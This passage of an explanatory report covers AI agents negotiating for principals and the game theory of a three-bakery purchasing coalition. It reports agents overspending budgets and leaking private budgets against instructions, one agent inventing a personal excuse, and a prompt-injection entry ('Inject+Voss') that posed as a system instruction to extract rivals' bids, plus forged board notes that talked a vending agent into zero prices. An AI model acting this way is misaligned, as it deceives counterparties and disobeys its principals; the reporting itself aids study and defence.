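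Another model, GPT-4.5, rated how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations they also earned more points overall, mainly because they avoided failed negotiations, which were worth only 500 points out of a possible 3,500. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents claimed more.

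MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the entries. One, named "The Art of the Deal", was instructed to win by ruthless tactics, and its counterparts walked away so often that it struggled to win anything. The other, "Therapist 2.0", first built rapport and then used what it had learned to get as much as it could, which worked much better. The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked out its goals, the importance of each issue and when to walk away before every negotiation, and hid this reasoning from the other side.

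These results are correlations, since the participants chose their own wording and the warm entries may have differed from the cold ones in other ways. The scoring also directly rewarded making a good impression. NegoMate's advantage could shrink with newer models that prepare before answering without being told to.

Very different instructions may explain why the competition seems to contradict Project Deal. Competitors wrote whole strategies and had five days to test them for the final round, whereas Anthropic's employees mentioned a preferred style in a short chat. The competition also produced far more data, which made an effect easier to detect. In *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel to Project Deal, Claude agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices. Anthropic re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected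 how well the agents negotiated more than the instructions did. Even so, a principal who cannot afford the best model may gain something by telling a cheaper one how to prepare.

### Choosing among many offers

An agent that haggles well can still buy from the wrong seller. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated a market where agents had to search for sellers, question them, and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a place with live music and outdoor seating, and an order that missed any requirement was worth nothing. The agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5.

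When the market gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. The agents did worse with an ordinary text search, but the leading models still beat a shopper who simply picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu.

Longer lists of search results also reduced the customers' total gain. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, the gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (which Bansal and colleagues ran with minimal reasoning) and by 65% with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

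The agents also tended to take the first offer that arrived. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first of three proposals between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o took the first every time in some conditions. An agent has less reason to do this than a person in a hurry, because it can usually wait another second and lose almost nothing. If Alder's agent behaves this way, a mill gains more by replying quickly than by lowering its price, and approaching ten mills at once does little good because the agent ignores nine of the replies. A marketplace might reduce the problem by holding all offers until a set time and then releasing them together.

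Newer models still seem to have this weakness. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a similar failure in frontier models, which fixate on current bids instead of exploring the alternatives when they have several possible buyers. Its remedy is to train a model specifically for markets with many buyers, since earlier training of this kind had covered only one-on-one bargaining.

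### Deals the principal did not want

Agents in these experiments sometimes broke their instructions outright. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its principal's budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. The stronger models did so less often, but o3, which got the best prices overall, still went over budget in 2.7% of cases, more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives an example from this work in which a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone and the agent agreed to pay $900.

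Several of the weaker models made a different error when they had large budgets, sometimes paying more than the retail price. Often the seller's agent asked about the budget, the buyer's agent revealed it despite instructions to keep it private unless necessary, and the seller's agent raised its price to match. Agents with larger budgets also generally got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the smallest and largest budgets. Part of that gap arises because a buyer with little money can only afford to buy at a large discount. Even so, a principal who is willing to pay $1,000 but hopes to pay $700 would be wise to give the agent the lower figure first.

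Other agents kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its final one, until the 30 rounds ran out. This happened mostly with weak models on low budgets, where there was often no price that both sides could accept.

Ordinary software can prevent the worst of these errors by refusing any payment above a fixed limit, much as the freight brokers' system kept the language model from choosing the price. But it can't check whether the principal wants the item. In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned, because it had guessed his taste correctly but had no information about his belongings.

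Project Swap measured how well agents knew their principals' preferences. Each participant ranked ten books, and Anthropic checked whether the agent, after a five-minute chat with that person, would have ranked them in the same order. Agent and person agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The market fell short of the best possible result mostly because the agents lacked information about their principals, and much less because they traded badly. Better bargaining would not have fixed that, but a longer interview might have. Alder's agent has an easier job because one kilo of a given flour is much like another, but it still needs to know if the bakery has just changed its recipe.

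Agents may also say things that aren't true. In Project Deal, two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog when one of them apologised for a slow reply and said it had been busy "moving into my new place". The agent had made this up, and Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. The false excuse did no harm, and the outing went ahead. In a business negotiation, a made-up delivery date or rival offer could mislead the other side and leave the principal to answer for it.

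### Talking an agent into a bad deal

An opponent can cause such errors on purpose through prompt injection, which hides an instruction in a message so that the model receiving it obeys the sender instead of its own principal. In the negotiation competition, an agent called "Inject+Voss" sent its counterparts what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening bid to their final one, with an assurance that the agent would not see the answer. Many counterparts complied, and the agent became one of the best at winning value for itself. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, it also ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left on counterparts, which hurt its overall score, though a bad impression may not hurt an agent in a single deal between strangers.

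Bansal and colleagues tested five kinds of manipulation in businesses' descriptions of themselves: fake awards, fake reviews, warnings about food poisoning at competitors, and two strengths of prompt injection. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, were easy to fool, and the injections often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business. GPT-4.1 resisted most of the tactics, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave way to some of the stronger injections, and Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the models most likely to accept the first offer, so an agent that resists manipulation may still choose carelessly.

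These tests used fixed texts, but a determined opponent can keep trying until something works. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how Anthropic put an agent named Claudius in charge of a vending machine in the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal, which reported the results in December 2025. Nearly 70 journalists dealt with it over Slack. They twice persuaded it to cut every price to zero, first by appealing to its supposed "communist roots" and later with forged board meeting notes that suspended its AI supervisor's authority. Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, gave them all away, and ended more than $1,000 in debt.

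The journalists were trying to break the shop themselves, for fun. A dishonest business could have an agent make the same attempts against thousands of sellers at once and keep using whatever worked. Letting only an authenticated person change prices would make forged notes useless, whereas a better-trained model might still believe a more convincing forgery.

### Advice or delegation

Principals who worry about such mistakes might prefer an agent that only gives advice. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 243 people who played a trading game in groups of three. The players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them, and nobody knew what the chips were worth to the others. On each turn one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two could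 accept or decline.

Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help that players could use or decline on every turn. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. A delegate made the move for the player, who could not stop it.

When asked which kind of AI help they would want in future, 44% of the players chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none. Many said they liked to stay in control. But only the delegate seemed to raise the groups' total gains. In an earlier experiment, groups of people without AI had achieved 53.7% of the possible gains. Access to the delegate added an estimated 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser.

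The 8.4-point estimate for the delegate is shaky. Its p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 after the usual correction for making three comparisons, so it was no longer statistically significant. The estimate is also suspiciously large, and part of it is probably luck. Games played entirely by agents reached 59.5%, only 5.8 points above the human groups, whereas players with the delegate let it make just under half of their offers.

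The study attributes the difference to people watering down good advice. Players with an adviser changed 29% of the offers they had asked it for, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 31% of those who consulted the coach altered their offer afterwards. People tend to favour modest, even swaps, which feel fair but forgo some of the possible gains. Time pressure may also have contributed, because the model took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left players less time to consider its advice, whereas the delegate acted for them.

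Zhu, Thain and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent acts unless its principal objects within a set period. That would suit a baker who can look at a phone between batches, but not a negotiation that ends in two seconds. A principal who checks every offer also saves little effort by having an agent.

### What the tests leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from negotiations between two parties over a price. The lease and job negotiations covered several issues but still had only two sides. The simulated restaurant market had hundreds of agents, but every sale was between one customer and one business. Even in the three-player chip game, each trade was between two people. The results are therefore relevant to how the bakeries' agents would haggle with the mill, but hardly relevant to how they would divide the $150 among themselves or respond if a hotel's agent tried to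 lure Birch away.

The agents in these tests also had little history to draw on. Competition entries met once in each scenario with no memory of earlier deals, and the agents in the restaurant market did not learn from past orders. An agent that tricks a mill into revealing its lowest price might do well in such a test but find the following week that the mill no longer answers. A test without a second meeting may be realistic for a ten-minute coalition of strangers, but the three bakeries buy flour every week and could easily meet again.

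## What a coalition is and when it holds together

Cooperative game theory is the branch of game theory that studies how groups form and share what they gain. It starts from what each possible group could earn and mostly ignores the order of offers.

### What counts as a coalition

A coalition needs separate principals, an agreement to act jointly, and a result to divide. Several familiar arrangements have only some of these.

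If one chain owned all three bakeries, their buying agents could still place a joint order, but they would be a team. The whole saving would go to the chain, so nobody would have to divide it. *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (Horling and Lesser, 2005) makes a similar distinction: members of a team try to do what is best for the team, while members of a coalition pursue their own interests. It is less strict about ownership, though, and also allows fully cooperative agents to form coalitions.

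A sale involves separate principals and an agreement, but buyer and seller don't act jointly. The mill hands over flour, the bakery hands over money, and each keeps what it receives. Two bakeries that pool their orders do form a coalition, because they face the mill as a single customer. (Theorists often count a buyer and a seller as a coalition of two as well, and the mathematics below works for both.)

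In a market, many agents trade under common rules without any joint plan. A shared habit doesn't even require common rules. If every bakery in town orders on Monday because the mill grinds on Sunday, the mill may well cut its Monday price, but the bakeries have promised one another nothing, so any of them can switch to Tuesday without breaking an agreement.

Horling and Lesser also describe congregations, long-lived groups whose members have no single goal but find it easier to meet suitable partners there, as people do in a club. The public directory where the bakeries' agents met resembles a congregation. A coalition forms for one purpose and, in their account, dissolves when the need has passed, when the group no longer suits its purpose, or when too many members have left. It may also have a leading agent that speaks for the rest. If Alder's agent did all the negotiating with the mill,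 the group would still be a coalition rather than a team, as long as Birch and Cedar could refuse the terms.

### Three hard cases

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found it had about 10,000 agents working at once, and the agents sent 2.7 million messages. The agents were a team rather than a coalition, because they all worked for OpenAI. Its researchers divided them into groups, told some to look for a proof and others for a disproof, moved in agents from other problems, and passed useful ideas between groups.

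The agents also had no prize money to divide. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits the result to mathematicians at OpenAI. The company does not intend to claim the prize, and if it did, it would not need to calculate each agent's share.

Now suppose that Alder's and Birch's agents run on the same language model. They still have separate principals, so they remain rivals unless they agree to pool their orders, which would make them a coalition. Sharing a model may help them predict each other, and they may even make the same move without agreeing on it. The case would be different if the model's supplier had secretly instructed every copy to steer orders to a particular mill. The copies would then also be serving the supplier, like a team the bakeries don't know about.

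The agents of two mills may watch each other's public prices and follow every increase without exchanging a message. Customers could pay as much as if the mills had made a deal, but without an agreement there is no coalition. It is harder to tell whether a coalition exists if one agent posts a higher price for a minute at three in the morning and withdraws it unless the other follows, because the price then serves as a message.

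### The value function and the core

A value function, written v, gives the total payoff that each possible group can get on its own. Three agents can form seven groups, counting single agents, and twenty agents can form more than a million.

A bakery on its own saves nothing, and any two save $60. All three would save $150 at 90 cents a kilo, but suppose the mill now charges for a second van trip whenever an order exceeds 1,000 kilos. The three bakeries then save $120 if the trip costs $30, or $80 if it costs $70.

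Describing a group by a single total assumes that its members can pay one another. Theorists usually also assume that a group's results do not depend on what outsiders do, as *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core* explains. This second assumption would be wrong here if another group could buy most of the mill's flour first.

Adding an agent to a group can reduce the group's total value. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) give an example in which two agents together produce a value of 0.21. Adding a third agent reduces the total to 0.07, even though it is strong where the other two are weak, because coordination overhead grows faster than the group.

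The core is the set of divisions that no subgroup could improve on by leaving. Let a, b and c be the three bakeries' shares. No bakery may get less than zero, and no pair may get less than the $60 it could save alone:

a + b ≥ 60, a + c ≥ 60, b + c ≥ 60.

Each share appears twice in these conditions, so adding the conditions gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 180. The bakeries therefore need a total saving of at least $90.

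With $120 to divide, an equal split is in the core. Each bakery gets $40, so any pair has $80 and would get only $60 by leaving. Other divisions are also in the core, as long as no bakery gets more than $60. A division in the core can still be very unfair. For example, Alder and Birch could get $60 each and Cedar nothing.

With $80 to divide, the three bakeries still save more together than any pair does, but no division satisfies every pair, so the core is empty. *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (2015) gives the same example in different units, with each pair worth 3/4 and all three worth 1.

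Whether a division is in the core also depends on who is in the game. When the three bakeries save $150, an equal split of $50 each is in the core until the hotel offers Birch $65. Alder and Cedar could have offered Birch $66 to stay, which would have left them with $42 each instead of the $30 each they save without Birch. The hotel might then have raised its offer. In an open system, an agent can check a division only against the rivals it knows about.

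### The Shapley value

The core is the set of divisions that would hold, and it often contains many divisions or none. In 1951 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule that always gives exactly one division, based on what each member contributes. Each member receives its Shapley value, which is the average amount its arrival adds to the group's total, taken over all the orders in which the members could join one at a time.

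| When a bakery joins | What it adds if all three save $120 | What it adds if all three save $80 |
|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | $0 |
| Second | $60 | $60 |
| Third | $60 | $20 |
| **Average** | **$40** | **$26.67** |

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists three conditions and states that only this rule meets all three. If some players contribute nothing to any group, the others share the whole total. If two players exchange roles, they exchange shares. If the bakeries pool both a flour order and a sugar order, each bakery's share of the combined saving is the sum of its shares of the flour saving and the sugar saving.

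A coalition can break up even if its division of the savings meets all three conditions. When the three bakeries have $80 to share, the Shapley value gives any two of them $53.33 in total, but those two could save $60 without the third.

This can happen even when the core is not empty. Suppose the mill gives its discount only on Alder's account, and only for up to 1,000 kilos. Alder can then save $60 with either Birch or Cedar, and including both saves no more. The Shapley value is $40 for Alder and $10 for each of the others. But Alder and one partner could leave and share $60, instead of the $50 they get together under that division. The only division in the core gives Alder the full $60, because Alder can threaten to replace either partner with the other.

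### How an empty core leads to a cycle

Suppose the three agents in the $80 case begin with an equal split and nothing binds them until the order goes in. The table shows how many dollars each bakery would save if the mill took the order at that point.

| Latest agreement | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three share equally | 26.67 | 26.67 | 26.67 |
| Alder's agent suggests to Birch's that they drop Cedar | 30 | 30 | 0 |
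| Cedar's agent offers Birch $35 | 0 | 35 | 25 |
| Alder's agent offers Cedar $35 | 25 | 0 | 35 |
| Birch's agent offers Alder $35 | 35 | 25 | 0 |
| Cedar's agent offers Birch $35 | 0 | 35 | 25 |

At every step, both of the new partners do better than they did one line earlier. The last line is the same as the third, so the agents can repeat the cycle forever. Someone could propose a three-way order again at any point, but that would not end the cycle, because however the bakeries divide the $80, some pair gets $53.33 or less between them and would gain by leaving.

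Economists took an interest in this problem because, under the Coase theorem, parties who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. In 1981 Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published a counterexample with three firms, which Guzzini and Palestrini work through in *The empty core in the Coase theorem* (2009). Two factories produce smoke that raises a laundry's costs. Without a deal, the smaller factory earns 3,000, the larger one 8,000 and the laundry 24,000. The two factories could earn 15,000 together. The laundry could earn 31,000 with the smaller factory or 36,000 with the larger one, and all three could earn 40,000. To keep every pair from leaving, the three firms would need at least 41,000, half the sum of the pairs' earnings, so the core is empty. If they agree on 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000, for example, the smaller factory and the laundry can leave and take 5,500 and 25,500.

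In *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem*, Aivazian, Callen and McCracken (2009) had people bargain in games with and without a core, and varied who held which rights at the start. They found that the existence of a core had an important effect on the bargaining. The problems they had predicted arose when the core was empty and the participants' rights were poorly defined.

Faster bargaining doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't change what each group can save, so the core stays empty. Three bakers negotiating by telephone might make an offer every ten minutes and give up after an hour. Their agents could make an offer every second, or 600 in ten minutes, which would take them round the cycle nearly 200 times.

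Speed doesn't help, but looking further ahead might. The agents in the table look only one offer ahead. With more foresight, Birch's agent could work out that Cedar's $35 will be gone a second later and stay with Alder for $30. But it would also have to believe that Alder's agent will resist the next offer, and Alder's agent would have to believe the same of Birch's.

### What can stop the cycle

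A deadline is the simplest way to end the bargaining. If the mill closes its books at five o'clock, whichever pair has an agreement at that moment gets the discount. The bakeries then save $60 in total instead of $80, and one of them pays full price. A deadline also rewards waiting. Just before the close, the bakery left out can offer one of the others slightly more than its current share. For example, if bargaining has reached the last line of the table, Alder's agent could offer Cedar $26 and keep $34.

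Switching costs may do better, because they can preserve the three-way order. If two bakeries abandon an equal split of $80 to share $60 equally, each gains only $3.33, so charging each of them more than that for breaking the agreement would keep them in. A pair is harder to protect. If Alder and Birch have $30 each, Cedar has nothing to lose and could offer Birch almost $60, so holding Birch would take a switching cost of about $30.

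Guzzini and Palestrini suggest that reputation can supply such a cost. In their model, each time a firm breaks an agreement, its next one becomes more expensive because potential partners trust it less. They prove that if these costs are high enough, an agreement among all three firms holds in Aivazian and Callen's example. They also show that any pair that forms will expand to include the third firm. In the bakery example, Alder and Birch could raise their shares from $30 to $35 each by admitting Cedar and giving it $10. The proof does not show that the firms will reach a first agreement. Reputation also works only if future partners learn who broke a deal, which may be hard to ensure when agents can change their names.

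The cost of making an agreement matters as well, and its effect is less obvious. Ronald Coase, after whom the theorem is named, replied to Aivazian and Callen that a world without transaction costs is of interest only as a step towards the real one. He seemed to think that real costs would make the problem smaller. Guzzini and Palestrini show that this depends on how the costs grow with the size of the group:

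- A fixed cost for each agreement helps. If any joint order costs $20 to arrange, a pair saves $40 after costs and all three save $60. An equal split then gives every pair $40, so no pair gains by leaving.
- A fixed cost for each member changes nothing. The bakeries are still $10 short of what they would need to satisfy every pair.
- Costs that rise faster than the number of members make an empty core more likely, as Aivazian and Callen had found.

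Robson (2012), in *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining*, also finds that such costs can help three parties to bargain successfully.

Cheap agents could therefore break up a coalition that the cost of paperwork had held together. Suppose the $20 pays for a clerk's time, and agents reduce that cost to almost nothing. The core becomes empty again, so the three agents start to outbid one another, and at the deadline one pair saves $60. The bakeries save no more in total than they did with the clerk, and one of them now gets nothing.

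Binding agreements also end the cycle. Guzzini and Palestrini report that the economist Peter Bernholz showed this for contracts that nobody can leave without every party's consent. Alder and Birch could sign a contract that gives them $30 each, then admit Cedar on terms that suit them. The bakeries would save the full $80, but the first two to sign would get most of it, so each bakery's agent would race to sign first rather than to make the last offer.

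Clear legal rights can have a similar effect. In the smoke example, the core is empty only if the factories may pollute freely. If they have to pay for the damage, running together would earn them only 15,000, and they would owe the laundry 16,000. So they shut down, and no pair can do better by making a separate deal.

The parties could also merge. Telser (2016), in *Core Theory Finds the Line between Firm and Market*, argues that a firm can handle an empty core but a market can't. If the bakeries merged their purchasing under one owner, their agents would be a team with no saving to fight over. Merging would make no sense for a single flour order, but it might for bakeries that had the same dispute every week.

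### When agents can choose only their group

So far, the members of a coalition could divide the saving as they liked. That isn't possible if, for example, the mill bills each bakery separately and the bakeries have no way to pay one another. Each agent can then choose only which group to join.

In *Hedonic Coalitions* (1980), Greenberg and Dreze studied people who care about both what they consume and which group they belong to. Theorists now use "hedonic game" to mean one in which each agent cares only about who is in its own group, not how the other agents group themselves.

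Suppose Cedar is on the far side of town, so that delivering to it adds a charge to every bill in its group. Each bakery's saving is then as follows:

| Group | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bakery alone | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Alder and Birch | $30 | $30 | – |
| Alder and Cedar | $10 | – | $10 |
| Birch and Cedar | – | $10 | $10 |
| All three | $25 | $25 | $25 |

Guo and colleagues use three tests of stability from earlier work such as *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002). A division into groups is Nash-stable if no agent would gain by moving to another group or going alone, regardless of how the move would affect the new group's members. It is individually stable if no agent could gain by such a move without making a member of the new group worse off. It is core-stable if no set of agents could all do better by forming their own group.

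If all three bakeries order together, the arrangement is Nash-stable, because a bakery that left on its own would lose its $25. But it is not core-stable, since Alder and Birch could leave together and get $30 each.

If Alder and Birch instead order together and Cedar orders alone, the arrangement is core-stable, because no group of bakeries could all do better by leaving. It is not Nash-stable, because Cedar would like to join them. But it is individually stable, because Cedar's arrival would cost Alder and Birch $5 each. If side payments were possible, Cedar could pay each of them $6 to let it in, and all three would gain.

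Every Nash-stable arrangement is also individually stable. *Testing Stability Properties in Graphical Hedonic Games* (2018) adds an even weaker test, in which the members of the group that an agent leaves can object as well. An arrangement can be Nash-stable without being core-stable, or the other way round, and some games have no arrangement that is both. *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (2018) gives an example with five players. In any group of three or more, two members would rather leave as a pair, so a core-stable arrangement can contain only pairs and single players. Because five is odd, at least one player is left alone and would gain by joining any of the pairs, so the arrangement is not Nash-stable.

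The protocol largely determines which test matters. If anyone can add a request to an open order, Nash stability matters, because Alder and Birch can't keep Cedar out. If the current members have to approve each newcomer, individual stability is enough to stop agents from moving one at a time. If agents can message each other privately, core stability matters, because two of them can plan to leave together.

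Some games have no stable arrangement, even when there is no money to divide. *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core* gives an example in which three players can form pairs and each prefers a different partner. Suppose Alder prefers Birch, Birch prefers Cedar and Cedar prefers Alder. Whichever pair forms, one member would rather be with the player left out, who would accept. Guo and colleagues describe a weak agent that gains by joining a strong one, while the strong one does better alone. The weak agent keeps joining and the strong one keeps leaving, so no arrangement is Nash-stable. A rule that let the strong agent refuse newcomers would end this cycle.

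These definitions assume that agents know which group they prefer. Guo and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 chose between groups almost at random when their values differed by less than about 0.15, and that Llama-3 did so below about 0.22, though both models are now several years old. In their test game, the smallest difference between two groups of unequal value was about 0.08. Their proof that a Nash-stable arrangement exists requires the agents' margin of error to be less than half of that, or about 0.04, so it does not cover the agents they tested.

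A second result gives a minimum probability of stability, which depends mainly on how consistent the agents are. An agent that always picks a slightly inferior group can still be part of a stable arrangement. But if its choice between the same two groups keeps changing, it may leave its partners even though nobody has made it a better offer.

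## How agents find partners and form a coalition

Coalition theory assumes that the players and the value of every group are known, but the bakeries' agents start without knowing either. Each has to find out who else buys flour and what those bakeries need. The agents then choose who will order together, agree on tasks and shares, place the order, and dissolve the coalition.

Agents may not go through these steps in order. *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees* (Sandholm, Larson and colleagues, 1999) separates three activities: dividing the agents into groups, finding the best plan for each group, and dividing each group's earnings among its members. These activities affect one another because the group an agent wants to join depends on the share it would get there. For example, Birch's agent may go back to looking for partners once it hears how Alder's agent wants to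 split the saving.

### Finding candidates and learning what they can do

The Agent2Agent standard (A2A) covers the first two steps. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes the version finalized in March 2026. Each agent has an Agent Card, a machine-readable file at a fixed place on its owner's website. The card lists the agent's skills, with examples of requests it can handle, and the ways to connect to it, in order of preference. Another agent uses the first connection on the list that it supports. The card is public even if the agent requires a login, so that newcomers can read it.

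The fixed place helps only if Alder's agent already knows which website to check. To find strangers, it needs a registry, such as a company catalogue or a public marketplace of agents. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* describes both but adds that A2A does not define a standard way to search them. If two bakeries' agents use different registries, they might never find each other.

*AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft for the IETF, the internet standards body, notes that an agent can look for others before or during a task. A baker could save a list of trusted bakeries in advance, which is safer than searching but leaves out unfamiliar ones.

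A card also leaves out much of what a possible partner needs to know. It may show that Birch's agent buys baking ingredients, but not that Birch needs 500 kilos this week or what share of a discount it would accept, so Alder's agent has to ask. Owners write their own cards, and Ghumare compares the examples in them to product copy, since other agents read them when deciding where to send work. Under A2A, agents are opaque to each other, so Alder's agent can't see the tools, memory, model or plans of Birch's agent. Proving that the other agent acts for Birch is a separate problem.

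### Why choosing a grouping is hard

A grouping divides all the agents into groups, with each agent in exactly one. Three bakeries have five possible groupings: all together, all alone, or any one of the three pairs with the remaining bakery alone. Four bakeries have 15, ten have 115,975, and twenty have about 52 trillion. The number grows so fast because a newcomer can join any group in any existing grouping, or stay alone. A computer checking a million groupings a second would need more than a year and a half to check them all for twenty agents.

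Agents have to search for a good grouping because larger groups often don't do better than smaller ones. If they always did, everyone should order together. Sandholm and colleagues point out that larger groups need more communication, may run out of time to coordinate, and may face antitrust penalties. For the bakeries, the charge for a second van trip could also make a larger group worse off.

The agents also have to work out what each group is worth, and twenty agents can form 1,048,575 groups. Payne and Riley note in *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (2026) that in some early methods, every agent calculated the value of every group it belonged to. With twenty agents, each would make 524,288 calculations, ten times as many in total as necessary. In Payne and Riley's method, an agent needs only its own number and the total number of agents to work out which groups to evaluate. Each agent evaluates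 about 52,000 groups, and no two agents evaluate the same one.

Their method also has each agent calculate the value of only those groups that include it, because an agent has no reason to calculate carefully for a group it will never join and may gain by lying. Cedar's agent, for example, might understate what Alder and Birch would save as a pair, so that they keep Cedar in. An agent could still misreport the value of its own groups. The method also requires every agent to know how many agents there are, which is difficult when they come and go.

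### A guarantee from a small part of the search

Sandholm and colleagues showed that n agents need to check only 2^(n−1) groupings to be sure of a reasonable result. For twenty agents, that is 524,288 groupings, or about one in every hundred million. A computer checking a million a second would finish in about half a second.

The agents check the grouping that keeps everyone together and every way of dividing everyone into two groups. This search includes every possible group, because any group can be paired with a group of all the remaining agents. Let G be the value of the most valuable group. If no group has a negative value, the best grouping in the search is worth at least G. With n agents, the best possible grouping has at most n groups, each worth at most G, so it is worth at most n × G. The search therefore finds a grouping worth at least 1/n of the best possible total.

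For twenty agents, the search guarantees only 5% of the best total. In the worst case, each agent would gain $1 alone and nothing in a group. The best total is then $20, but the search finds only $1 because none of the groupings it checks leaves more than one agent alone. Checking one more grouping, in which everyone is alone, rules out this case and doubles the guarantee to 10%. The worst remaining case is when the best grouping consists of ten valuable pairs.

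Agents with more time can continue from there, adding groupings with slightly fewer groups each time. *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2014) credits Sandholm and colleagues with the first method of this kind that guarantees the quality of its answer whenever it stops. For twenty agents, their formula gives these results:

| Groupings checked | Guaranteed share of the best total |
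|---|---|
| Fewer than 524,288 | None |
| 524,288 | 5% |
| 524,289 | 10% |
| 540,154 | 14% |
| About 23.6 million | 20% |

These are minimum figures, and the actual result may be much better. But a search of fewer than 524,288 groupings is certain to miss some group, which could be worth more than all the others combined. The minimum number of groupings to search doubles with each additional agent. At a million groupings a second, the search takes nine minutes for thirty agents and more than six days for forty, so the method won't work for a public directory with hundreds of members.

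In an earlier version of the work, *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees*, Sandholm and colleagues recommend that agents begin all together and consider which single group to split off, rather than start alone and look for mergers. This is because a search that only merges gives no worst-case guarantee until it has covered every grouping.

The same paper deals with agents that divide the search among themselves but have their own interests. Such an agent may not report a grouping that is good for everyone else but bad for its own principal. The paper proposes having a randomly chosen agent repeat another's part of the search and collect a penalty if it finds a better grouping than that agent reported. If every agent were certain to search honestly, the checker would never earn anything and would stop checking. The agents therefore settle into searching honestly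 most of the time and checking occasionally. A larger penalty makes honest searching more likely and checks rarer, but only if someone can collect it.

### Capping the size of groups

Agents can also shrink the search by considering only small groups. With a limit of three members per group, twenty agents can form 1,350 groups (20 groups of one, 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three) instead of more than a million. *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation* (Shehory and Kraus, 1998) uses a size limit in a method that needs no central planner.

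Suppose three more bakeries, Dogwood, Elm and Fir, join the first three. With the same cap, the six can form 41 groups. One round then goes as follows:

1. The agents contact one another and divide up the 41 groups, so that each has some to evaluate.
2. Each agent calculates what its groups would save and picks the best, judged here by the saving per member.
3. The agents announce their choices and compare them. Alder, Birch and Cedar would save $150 together, or $50 each, and no other group does as well.
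4. Those three form a coalition and drop out of the search.
5. The other agents delete every group that contained Alder, Birch or Cedar. Seven groups remain for the next round.

This method can miss the best overall grouping because it takes the best group available regardless of who will be left. Suppose Dogwood, Elm and Fir are so far apart that they save only $30 together, bringing the total to $180. Alder, Birch and Dogwood might have saved $140, and Cedar, Elm and Fir $130, for a total of $270. The method can't form these groups because it already placed Cedar in the first round.

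Shehory and Kraus proved limits on how far the result can fall below the best one possible under the cap on group size. Sandholm and colleagues noted this restriction in an earlier version of Shehory and Kraus's work. If the mill gives a discount only to groups of ten, agents that consider groups of at most three will not find it, and the proof does not limit how much they lose by missing it.

The cap reduces calculation, but Payne and Riley report that agents using Shehory and Kraus's way of dividing up the groups may still send an exponentially large number of messages in some cases. Two agents may also evaluate the same group, and some agents may do far more work than others.

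### What language models change

A language model can suggest partners without listing possible groupings. If told that Alder needs strong white flour before five in the morning, it may guess that nearby bakeries would be better partners than a hotel across the river. An older program could make that guess only if somebody had written a rule for it.

However, a model that suggests a group after considering only a few promising ones can't rule out that one it ignored is worth far more. A more capable model would have the same limit. Bădică and colleagues add that a language model's answers can be plausible but false. For example, it might recommend a bakery that has closed, or leave out the second van trip that a third member would require.

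The lack of a guarantee matters less in practice because the theorem allows for group values that follow no pattern, while real values often follow one. If twenty bakeries all need the same amount of flour and the mill publishes a price for each order size, a group's saving depends only on how many members it has. Two groupings with the same group sizes then have the same total, so only 627 of the 52 trillion possible groupings need checking. A model's general knowledge helps when it captures patterns like this, but an unusual case may not fit them.

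Combining the two methods is probably safest. A language model could narrow twenty candidates down to six, and an ordinary program could then calculate the value of all 203 ways of grouping those six. The program would certainly find the best grouping of the six, but the model might already have dropped a better partner. Using a program for the final comparison would also avoid the near-random choices that GPT-4 made when two groups were close in value.

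### Agreeing on tasks and shares

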